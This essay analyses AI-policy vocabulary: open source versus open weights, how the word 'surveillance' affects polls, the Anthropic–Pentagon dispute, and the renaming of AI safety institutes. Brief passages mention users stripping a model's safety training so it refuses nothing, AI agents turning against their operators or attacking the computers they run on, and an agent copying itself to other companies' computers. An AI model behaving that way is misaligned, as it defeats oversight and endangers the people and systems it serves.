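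The Commission is more lenient than the Open Source Initiative in two ways. It doesn't require the training code or detailed information about the data, and it allows a licence to forbid some dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate to the risk. A developer who published weights under a free licence that banned work on biological weapons could qualify for the EU's exemption and still fail the Open Source Initiative's test. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

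For most companies, the legal benefit of open-source status is modest because it only saves some paperwork, and developers of the most powerful models can't claim it. A reputation for openness may help companies more, especially with customers and lawmakers who don't read the licence.

### Why officials say "open weights"

Officials often avoid the dispute by describing what the developer released. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked for advice on powerful models with "widely available model weights". The UK AI Security Institute has written about managing the risks of "open-weight AI systems", in a post that *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites. The Trump administration used both terms in its 2025 AI Action Plan, which encouraged "open-source and open-weight" AI.

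*Beyond the Binary* (2026) defends the narrower term, arguing that "open source" often overstates how transparent a model is and that access to the weights is what lets people repurpose it. That access matters more for managing risk than the licence terms, which a criminal can ignore. "Widely available" is broader still, since it could include leaked weights.

These terms are more accurate, but "open" still sounds like praise. Before Peterson proposed "open source", a friend in marketing told her that people had already overused and abused the word "open".

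### Users who know what is missing

People who run models on their own computers can judge openness by what it lets them do. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 52,000 posts and 731,000 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for such users, from March 2023 to January 2025. The researchers used software to group the posts by topic, then closely read the discussions under more than 120 of them.

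Some members, whom the researchers call purists, wanted to protect the established meaning of "open source" but disagreed about what it implied. One camp required the data, code and weights, so that others could rebuild the model. Another thought the code for running a model was enough. They compared weights to the icons in a computer program, which open-source licences have never required developers to share. Under this second view, developers could call a model open source without releasing its weights, which is almost the reverse of open weights.

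Pragmatists cared more about what they could do with a release. One called a language model's source "economically useless" compared with the weights, since almost nobody could afford to retrain the model. Others pointed out that limits on commercial use rarely affect individuals or typical businesses. Members knew that Meta had its own reasons for releasing Llama, but many thought both sides benefited.

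Lee and colleagues conclude that critics should apply the charge of openwashing more precisely. Members of r/LocalLLaMA openly discussed the missing data and licence restrictions, so the label hadn't deceived them, and they built useful tools on partly open models. This is a good reason not to treat every incomplete release as a fraud. But it doesn't clear the companies, because the people most likely to be misled are lawmakers, journalists and buyers who don't read the forum. The study also can't show how common each view was, because one researcher coded a selected sample of heavily discussed posts, and the forum's members were already enthusiasts.

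### What voters may have understood

The public knows much less about these distinctions. AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports a YouGov survey of 1,118 American voters in September 2023, in which 47% opposed open sourcing powerful AI models and 23% supported it. The other 30% took neither side. Chance can't explain a lead of that size. For two answers to the same question, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

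$$
1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.47+0.23-(0.47-0.23)^2}{1118}}\approx 0.047
$$

or 4.7 points, compared with a gap of 24.

What the 47% opposed is much less certain. The institute explained that "open sourcing" a model typically means releasing its weights, but it had simplified the question because most respondents wouldn't know what weights were. A programmer might have thought of shared code that anyone can inspect, and someone who had never heard the term might have guessed its meaning from the words "open" and "powerful". The institute's director described voters as wary of spreading powerful models "to anyone who can get their hands on them". Respondents who pictured the policy that way were judging the risk of misuse and may not have considered competition or research.

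The word "powerful" also limits what the result shows, because a voter could oppose publishing the most capable models without objecting to the thousands of smaller ones. The 2023 survey came before the public debate over open weights in the summer of 2026, so it is weak evidence of what voters think now.

A split-ballot experiment could separate the effect of the label from opinion of the policy. Researchers would randomly divide respondents into three groups and ask whether companies should be allowed to "open source" powerful models, "release the weights" of them, or "let anyone download and modify" them, with one wording per group. All three groups would need the same explanation of what the company would publish, or the first might imagine a more complete release. "Weights" might make more people unsure, while "anyone" might remind them of criminals. The 2023 poll tested opinion under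 only one label, so it can't show whether either effect would be large.

### One label, four arguments

Arguments about competition usually depend only on the weights being open. A business that can download a model can run it privately or choose among hosting companies, so no single supplier can raise the price or withdraw the service. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) makes this case for reducing dependence on one provider. Mozilla found that the best open model trailed the closed leader by only three points on a capability index, at 60% of the price. But Smith and colleagues warn that a large company can use selective openness to strengthen its position, by making its tools the standard that everyone else builds on. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, argues that open-source software was meant to free computer users but freed developers instead. Open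 weights could likewise benefit the firms that build products more than the people who use them.

The argument about national strength is that developers around the world build on models they can download, so the country that supplies those models gains influence over standards and values. Smith and colleagues note that users found China's DeepSeek wouldn't discuss Tiananmen Square. Governments that fear foreign control can also fund their own models. Switzerland has funded one whose developers published the weights, data and training code. Interconnects combined the national argument with the stricter meaning of openness when it promoted Olmo 3 as America's "truly open" reasoning models. However, a country may need only good weights and a permissive licence to gain influence abroad.

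The best argument for the strict definition is transparency. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* argues that open-source AI helps people audit systems, trace the sources of data and do safety research. Weights alone support some of this work, because researchers can examine a model's internal workings and attack its safeguards more thoroughly than they could through a chatbot. But researchers can't recover all of the training data from the weights. A company that publishes only weights therefore can't justifiably claim the full benefits of transparency, which depend on disclosing more.

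Opponents of open release worry most about misuse. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that users with the weights can remove a model's safety training so that it no longer refuses any request, and that nobody can undo a release. According to Mozilla, open models match the abilities of closed ones after roughly four months, which leaves little time to prepare defences. Supporters of openness answer that the relevant risk is the additional harm from publishing the weights, since criminals can also misuse closed models and other technologies. They are right to measure the risk this way, but the additional harm can change with each more capable model.

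The misuse argument applies to any model with public weights, regardless of its licence or how much its developer discloses about the data. A law against "open source AI" that used the Open Source Initiative's definition would ban Olmo and allow Llama, even though anyone can download both. Policymakers in Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and, Mozilla reports, decided against it.

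## Does the word “surveillance” change support for monitoring with AI?

Any government that restricts powerful AI models has to find out who is building them, which means monitoring a few companies and their computer chips. Critics sometimes call this surveillance. People also use the word for watching the public with AI, such as through cameras that recognise faces in a crowd, which may mean monitoring millions of citizens. Nearly all the evidence on wording concerns this second kind of monitoring, and most of the experiments changed what the government would do, not the word used to describe it.

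### Pew's experiment on phone and email records

In June 2013, newspapers used leaked documents to reveal that the US National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls. iMediaEthics' *Why 3 Polls on NSA Snooping Produce Wildly Contradictory Results* compares two polls that soon followed. Pew found a 15-point majority in favour of the programme, while CBS News found a 20-point majority against it. The difference between these margins is 35 points, which would result if about 18 in every 100 people changed sides.

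Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013) reports an experiment from that July that tested how much wording affected support. Interviewers asked 2,002 American adults whether they would favour or oppose the government collecting data on "nearly all" phone calls or emails in the country, and randomly varied four parts of the description.

| What varied | Versions | Effect on support |
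|---|---|---|
| Oversight | "With court approval", or no mention of courts | +12 points with courts |
| Purpose | "As part of anti-terrorism efforts", or no purpose | +9 points with the purpose |
| Kind of data | Details such as dates and phone numbers, or the content of calls and emails | Higher for details |
| Medium | Phone calls, or emails | Almost none |

Support was 41% when the question described the government collecting only the details, with court approval, to fight terrorism. It was 16% when the question described the government collecting the content and mentioned neither courts nor terrorism. About 250 people heard each of these two versions, so the 25-point gap had a 95% margin of error of about 7.6 points before any adjustment for weighting.

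Court approval is a safeguard, so people who heard about it were judging a different policy and had good reason to like it more. Mentioning the anti-terrorism purpose is closer to emphasis framing, since the programme had that purpose whether or not an interviewer mentioned it. Neither result measures the effect of the word "surveillance". Pew Research Center's *July 11-14 and 18-21, 2013 Omnibus surveys* (2013) opened every version of the questionnaire with "the debate over the U.S. government's surveillance programs", so if the word reduced support, it did so in every group.

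More people opposed the programme than favoured it in every version of the question, but in another Pew survey that month, 50% approved of the government's data collection and 44% disapproved. Pew attributed this to the experiment asking about a programme the government might run, while the other survey asked about one it was already running. That may be right, but the other survey also left out the words "nearly all", so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking about an existing programme.

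### Faces, number plates and purposes

Recent surveys also suggest that support for monitoring depends heavily on its purpose. The National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers* describes a survey of 1,435 American adults about cameras that record the license plates of passing cars. While 88% thought it acceptable for police to use the cameras to find missing or abducted children, only 18% thought it acceptable to use them to monitor protests. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews a study of phone tracking that found a similar pattern. Almost 70% supported tracking someone who seemed likely to commit a crime, but more people opposed than supported tracking at protests and voting locations.

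The National Policing Institute concluded that "messaging does not move these views but governance does". One-sided messages changed policy preferences by −4.4 and +3.0 points. If the institute divided its sample into three equal groups, each difference would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true effects could be zero or twice as large. On governance, respondents chose safeguards, and 57.5% said their support would increase if their police adopted them. But people often predict their own reactions badly, and the institute didn't test this prediction by describing a programme with those safeguards to a random group, which is how Pew had tested the effect of court approval.

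The answer options mattered too. Although 54% opposed police use of the cameras in their community, Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition* reports that only a third wanted to end existing programmes. Another 45% would keep them with new restrictions, a choice missing from the support-or-oppose question.

YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) found a similar tension among 1,003 Americans. Asked about the government using facial recognition to monitor a citizen's face in public, 9% said it was always acceptable, 52% said it was acceptable only when the person was under investigation for a crime, and 26% said it was never acceptable. Yet 43% supported banning police from using the technology, so at least 17% favoured a ban without having said "never". Some of them may accept facial recognition in principle but doubt that police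 would use it only on suspects.

In Britain, Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* reports that 64% supported funding 40 vans that would scan faces to "identify wanted criminals", with 17% opposed. Neither this question nor YouGov's question about a ban used the word "surveillance", so the word doesn't explain why the British and American results differ. The Ipsos question gave the vans a popular purpose, and the British and American publics may also disagree.

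Experiments that vary the system or the argument have the same limitation. *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) compares reactions in China, Europe and the United States to conventional traffic cameras, AI-enhanced ones, and an AI system that publicly shames offenders. The shaming system combined facial recognition, disclosure of personal details and public display, so the results can't show which feature people disliked. In *The End of Speed Traps and Ticket Quotas* (2024), researchers increased Americans' support for traffic cameras without renaming them, by presenting them as a way to prevent police from issuing tickets to raise money.

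In *Urban Privacy and Surveillance*, Strover and Hurdogan gave 1,060 residents of Austin, Texas, scenarios that varied who would use city cameras and why. The residents were highly sensitive to who received the data. The word "surveillance" may affect opinion partly by suggesting that the police or intelligence agencies will receive it, since many people associate the word with them.

People may also be unsure what the word means. Bunwaree, Stawarz and colleagues (2024), in *How well do people understand work monitoring terminology?*, asked 100 British adults to define terms used about workplaces. Participants rated themselves familiar with "monitoring", "tracking" and "surveillance", but their definitions contained only 20%, 15% and 13% of the elements the researchers were looking for. The score for "surveillance" is low partly because the marking scheme listed 13 elements for that word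 and only 6 for "tracking"; participants supplied almost twice as many correct elements for "surveillance". The researchers defined "monitoring" as a general term that includes surveillance, so a pollster who swaps the two words may also change the policy being described.

### How governments name cameras

France made an unusually clean change of label. A 2011 security law, quoted in *De la vidéosurveillance à la vidéoprotection*, replaced the word "vidéosurveillance" with "vidéoprotection" in all French laws and regulations. The cameras stayed the same. In La Lettre du cadre territorial (2012), the researchers Anne-Cécile Douillet and Séverine Germain place the new name in a longer change of policy, in which the state went from regulating cameras to actively promoting them. (Britain likewise replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its AI institute in 2025.)

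Some French deputies later tried to reverse the change in a bill for the 2024 Olympics. Their amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, would have restored "vidéosurveillance" throughout the country's internal security code. They said research had shown that officers on the street protect people and property, and they objected to a name that assumed cameras do too. "Protection" describes a hoped-for result, and Americans were more willing to spend money on several problems when the question named a result. But many readers also see a judgement in "surveillance", and the French renaming came with no randomised poll to show which word had more effect.

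The EU's AI Act uses a more technical term, "remote biometric identification". This means identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The Act bans police from doing this in real time in public places, except for purposes such as searching for abduction victims, preventing a terrorist attack and finding suspects in certain serious crimes. The Reclaim Your Face coalition, which campaigned for a stricter ban, called the practice "biometric mass surveillance".

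The legal term "remote biometric identification" and the campaigners' term "mass surveillance" can both accurately describe the use of the same camera. Police may be looking for one suspect, but the system has to scan every passer-by to find them. The legal term describes the technique without indicating how many people it affects. The campaigners' term emphasizes that number but leaves out the purpose of the scanning. Some practices fit only one of the terms. Searching old footage for a face is remote biometric identification even if police do it once, and buying everyone's location records could be mass surveillance without involving any biometric data.

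### What Anthropic and the Pentagon meant

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, publicly disagreed about the terms of Anthropic's contract. Anthropic wanted the contract to prohibit using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and "mass domestic surveillance". The department refused any restrictions beyond those already in law.

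Both sides said they opposed mass surveillance. DW quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". If such surveillance is illegal by definition, a contract that allows only lawful uses already rules it out, and Anthropic's exception is redundant.

Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, used a broader meaning in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine these scattered records into a "comprehensive picture of any person's life". He counted this as mass surveillance and argued that it was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. The two sides could therefore both condemn "mass surveillance"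 while disagreeing about whether Claude should analyse purchased data.

Anthropic's term exempted lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, so it offered little protection to people outside the United States. Amodei's statement also did not specify how many Americans the government would have to watch before surveillance counted as "mass". The Pentagon's phrase, "any lawful use", avoids naming any unpopular activity, but it does not specify which uses are lawful, and what it permits can change whenever the law does.

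Anthropic and defence leaders also disagreed about who should decide. According to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), defence leaders accused Anthropic of trying to "personally control" the military. Anthropic replied in a later statement that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

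### Polls on the dispute

Several pollsters asked about the dispute within two weeks, and their questions described it differently.

| Poll in 2026 | Case for company limits | Case for military access | Limits | Access | Limits, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, February | Companies may restrict uses, including for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons | Companies must give the military full access, for national security | 53% | 29% | 65% |
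| The Economist/YouGov, March | Companies may restrict how the military uses their AI | The military may use AI "any way it wants" | 44% | 25% | 64% |
| Change Research, March | Anthropic limits military uses "to prevent misuse" | Defense Secretary Hegseth says companies must support national defence without conditions | 47% | 31% | 60% |

The first row paraphrases a poll question from ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a memo for a technology think tank. That question mentioned surveillance, while the one from The Economist/YouGov (2026) did not. Support for company limits was nine points higher in the ITIF poll, almost entirely because fewer people were undecided. Among people who chose a side, the split was the same. This suggests that the word had little effect, but the evidence is weak because the polls differed in other ways. For example,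 the phrase "any way it wants" in the Economist/YouGov question makes the military's position sound reckless, which could have offset the missing reference to surveillance.

Naming the people involved may have mattered more than the word "surveillance." In the ITIF poll, 58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans backed company limits, a 15-point gap. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found a 64-point gap when the question named Hegseth, with 78% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans siding with Anthropic. Republicans may have been supporting a member of Trump's cabinet, though some objected to a company restricting how people use its product. One compared Anthropic to a company that makes forks and forbids people to use them right-handed.

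The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has the most useful set of exact questions. ARI commissioned the survey of 2,200 adults in March. One question asked whether the government should be allowed to use AI to "continuously track and analyze the communications and movements of American citizens". It didn't use the word "surveillance", and 62% opposed the idea while 24% supported it. Another asked about protecting privacy and constitutional rights by limiting the government's "artificial intelligence surveillance tools", and 57% supported limits while 26% opposed them.

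A vivid description can evidently produce strong opposition without the label. But the same respondents answered both questions, and rejecting a practice is different from supporting "limits" on it. Someone who wants no AI surveillance might oppose limits that imply some would continue.

A third question asked about safeguards against both domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and 66% supported them. Because the question combined the two, it can't show how many people would support safeguards against surveillance alone. ARI's headline, *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026), was broader still. About three quarters did want a human to approve lethal force, and a similar share were concerned about AI surveillance, but support for limits on surveillance tools was well below that.

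The purpose of military access also mattered. In a poll by the advocacy group Demand Progress (2026), 53% of voters thought the government should not be able to compel unrestricted access to AI for military operations, and 66% thought so when the purpose was analysing citizens' personal data. Many people may have answered these polls without having a real opinion, since 56% of ITIF's respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

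### Monitoring developers and chips

Supporters of monitoring AI development usually call it "reporting" or "know your customer". President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government, until President Trump revoked it in 2025. "Know your customer" comes from banking, where the law requires identity checks on customers to prevent money laundering. In 2024 the Biden administration proposed a similar rule requiring American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to identify their foreign customers.

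Critics of monitoring have used harsher words for it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in 2023 against "stringent AI model licensing and surveillance", which he expected to concentrate power. In 2025, some members of Congress proposed requiring exported AI chips to verify their location, to help catch smugglers. That August, the chipmaker Nvidia published a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." that argued against building controls into chips.

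These words describe different policies. Under a reporting rule, the developer supplies the information and knows what it has disclosed. Under a know-your-customer rule, a cloud company collects information about someone else. A location check shows where a chip is, while spyware would reveal what its owner is doing with it. Critics can fairly object that a cloud company may have to examine customers' work to tell whether they are training a dangerous model, and that a system built to identify customers could later collect more. Supporters can answer that counting chips and the hours they run reveals far less about anyone than reading their messages.

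None of the experiments on cameras or phone records tested these names, and their results may not carry over. People asked about phone records can imagine the government watching them, but few have rented enough chips to train a large model, so they may not imagine being monitored that way. The phrase "AI surveillance" is especially likely to confuse poll respondents because it could mean watching AI companies or using AI to watch people. Even "monitoring the use of AI" could suggest officials reading someone's conversations with a chatbot. In YouGov's June survey, only 24% thought it acceptable for the government to monitor US citizens' online activity.

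## What does “AI safety” mean, and why do institutions rename it?

Governments usually cite safety as their reason for monitoring AI developers. In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced an "AI Safety Institute" to test advanced models, and Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" for other governments. By June 2025, both institutes and the summits had dropped "safety" from their names. Some observers concluded that governments were changing course, and others that they were continuing the same work under a more popular name. Both groups could find evidence for their view because "safety" had always had more than one meaning.

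### Four meanings

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) explain in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that, to engineers, safety means preventing a system from endangering its surroundings. People who certify aircraft and nuclear reactors use the word this way, and so do some AI researchers. For example, the influential 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* dealt with "accidents", such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because its instructions didn't forbid it.

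"AI safety" can also mean preventing catastrophe, such as human extinction. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, trace this meaning to people who worried about superintelligence in the mid-2000s. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that even broad definitions often end up focusing on catastrophe. Wikipedia, for example, defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks.

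Other people use "AI safety" to include harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about loans or medical care. The British institute included them when it opened, promising to "explore all the risks", according to eWeek. Researchers who specialise in these harms more often call their subject AI ethics.

For companies that run chatbots, "safety" often means content moderation, such as filters that block instructions for making weapons. People who object to what the filters block may call this "censorship".

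A word with as many meanings as "safety" can attract a large majority. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the popular aim of "people's safety against AI harms" didn't specify which harms, so someone afraid of extinction and someone afraid of an unfair hiring program could both have chosen it.

### Safety, security and intent

People usually distinguish safety from security by intent. Lin and colleagues define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as resisting deliberate attacks. In their example, someone sending a message that random noise might garble can add a checksum, a short code computed from the text that lets the recipient detect errors. But an adversary could alter the message and compute a new checksum, so protection against tampering requires a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car may be safe in ordinary traffic but easy to hack, and a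 security failure becomes a safety failure if a hacker makes the car crash.

Classifying problems by intent gives an odd answer when someone misuses a model. If a chatbot helps a terrorist with a biological weapon, the terrorist's intent makes this a security problem, even though nobody has stolen or tampered with the model. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026) describes another test, from Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety concerns harm that a system does to its environment and security concerns harm that the environment does to the system. By that test, the chatbot's help is a safety problem.

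AI agents that turn against their operators are also hard to classify. Lin and colleagues treat misaligned objectives as a safety problem, while *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) counts AI systems that attack the computers they run on as a security threat. It also recommends that the field agree on its terms.

Khlaaf and Myers West object more broadly that the AI industry has borrowed the language of safety engineering without its discipline, which they call "safety revisionism". In nuclear power, society first decided how much risk to accept. The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, similar to the risks of everyday life. Engineers could then assess a plant against such a limit. AI developers use terms such as "safety case", which in engineering means a structured argument that a system is safe enough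 for a particular use. But society has set no threshold for AI models, and many are not built for a particular use, so a developer can call a model safe by a standard it chose itself.

This objection is strongest when companies sell models for military or medical purposes, where thresholds already exist for other equipment. It is harder to apply to catastrophes that have never happened. Nuclear engineers estimated the odds of rare accidents from the failure rates of parts such as valves and pumps, but a language model has no comparable parts. Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse proponents of "AI safety" of invoking existential risk to speed up military adoption of AI. This accusation may be true of some companies, but not of the campaigners who cited the same risk when they asked for a pause.

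### The British institute

On 14 February 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

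*UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*, in the trade publication Infosecurity Magazine, disagreed and called the renaming a significant shift in the institute's mission. The institute's stated remit did change, from covering social harms at its launch to excluding bias. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

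Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He said the change matched "public expectations" of such an institute, but cited no poll. He kept the most speculative part of the old agenda, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. Dropping the word "safety" therefore moved the institute closer to one meaning of AI safety, preventing catastrophe, and further from another, reducing present harms.

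AI Now (2025), where Khlaaf and Myers West work, criticised the institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI. The press release announced that the institute "will" work with the laboratory, but Kyle's letter described scientists who already collaborated closely with the laboratory. The renaming may therefore have publicised the relationship more than it changed it.

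### The American institute and the summits

On 3 June 2025, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick's reason was more combative than Kyle's. He said "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" and would no longer limit innovators.

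In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie quotes a statement that welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) argued instead that the US had shifted from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness.

The centre's list of tasks supports both views. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But it would also compare American AI with that of adversaries and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is a task for trade negotiators rather than safety testers. The list mentioned "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems, while Kyle's warning about the models themselves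 was not limited to those of adversaries.

The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with President Trump's order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Morales (2026), in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that Trump thinks AI has only a branding problem. The new term spread quickly in government. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, report that the department told staff to use it in emails, speeches and official titles, but not in legal language.

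Other changes probably affected the centre's work more than either new name did. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Former officials said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think the centre could gain influence and money. Congress may eventually establish the centre in law. A House committee advanced a bill to do so in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

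The summits dropped "safety" before either institute did. The second, in May 2024, was called the AI Seoul Summit, and its agenda added innovation and inclusivity. Paris hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit a year later. The later summits covered more subjects than the first, such as jobs and access to AI in poorer countries, so the old title would have been too narrow. But the change also suited governments that associated safety with regulation. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

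The titles of American executive orders changed in a similar way. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) concerned "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI. In June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House). Both titles refer to security, perhaps because the word suggests protection from enemies rather than restrictions on companies.

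### One Chinese word for both

Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute is difficult to translate into Chinese, which normally uses the same word, *anquan* (安全), for safety and security. Zhao, who works on cybersecurity at Wuhan University, opens a May 2026 paper with this example and asks Chinese scientists and engineers to separate the two ideas.

Zhao is mainly concerned with engineering. Suppose a carmaker argues that its self-driving system handles every known hazard, but an attacker could install a software update that changes how the car perceives the road. The attack is a security threat that undermines the safety argument. If a Chinese document uses *anquan* for both safety and security, a reviewer may check the list of hazards again without asking how the company protects its updates. The distinction also disappears from technical phrases such as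 "safety-security co-assurance", which becomes something like "*anquan*-*anquan* co-assurance".

Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* (安保), a word associated with guarding people and property, for security. Zhao recommends an exception for official names in China's laws and technical standards, which already use *anquan* for cybersecurity and data security. Writers could add the English term in brackets when they first use either word. Zhao's examples show how confusion could arise, but the paper doesn't measure how often it does, and Chinese speakers can often tell from context which meaning applies.

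If China and the United States agreed to cooperate on "AI safety", the Chinese text would probably say AI *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. A literal translation of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" would use *anquan* twice. American officials might expect to discuss accidents and loss of control, while Chinese officials could reasonably raise cyberattacks or threats to the state. Each side could then accuse the other of changing the subject. Negotiators could avoid much of this by naming the specific harm they want to discuss, such as an AI agent that copies itself to another company's computers.

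### How OpenAI talks about safety

Companies choose between these words too. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied OpenAI's public language from December 2015 to July 2025. They collected 424 articles from its website and 30 research publications that mentioned ethics. They grouped related words, such as "safe" and "safety", into 75 concepts and used software to count each concept by year. They also read the relevant documents to see how OpenAI used the word "ethics". The table shows some of their counts for the website.

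| Concept | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

OpenAI evidently adjusts its vocabulary to its audience. Only 16 of the 424 articles contained "ethics" or a related word, compared with 31 of the 180 research publications. The article that used it most announced a new compliance chief, whose previous job at Uber had "ethics" in its title. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mentioned ethics in the text. Of the three research publications that used the word most, two had outside co-authors.

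The counts are raw totals, so they rise when a company publishes more, even if its emphasis stays the same. They also mix different senses of a word. The 143 uses of "policy" in 2017 mostly came from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that a program follows to choose its next action. The ethics row may count articles rather than mentions. Its total for the whole period is 16, which matches the number of articles containing the word, although five of those articles used it more than once. The true total could be as high as 26, which would still mean about 65 mentions of safety for every mention of ethics.

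Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and increasingly omits the vocabulary of ethics. The first claim is plausible, but the website figures don't show a decline in mentions of ethics. OpenAI's articles didn't mention ethics from 2015 to 2018, and they mentioned it most in 2024. The company seems to have preferred "safety" from early on and then used it far more. The study covers only OpenAI, so it can't show whether other companies did the same.

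### Safety and ethics as rivals

The choice between "safety" and "ethics" often signals which harms a person considers most urgent. A 2023 Nature editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics who share this view argue that talk of extinction distracts from biased or abusive systems, and that this suits technology companies because they would rather discuss hypothetical machines than their current products.

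*Big bang, low bar* responds to the editorial by arguing that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. *What Is AI Safety?* argues that the field should not draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms. People who accept either argument can still disagree about funding, since a government that pays for one kind of research may have less left for the other.

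Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, about either existential threats from AI, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The later experiments also asked how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

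Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. Every group in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

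One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the same comparison showed an increase of 0.11 points (p = 0.45), which implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A few headlines are therefore unlikely to distract people much, although a small effect remains possible.

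The experiments tested only part of the critics' claim. Participants rated each risk separately, so they never had to choose which one the government should tackle first. They saw the headlines once, while critics worry about years of news coverage and its influence on journalists, funders and politicians. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants from an online panel and balanced them for gender and ideology, but they weren't a random sample of the public. When Kyle removed bias from the British institute's remit, he was deciding how to use a limited staff and budget, and the experiments didn't examine how risks compete for such resources.

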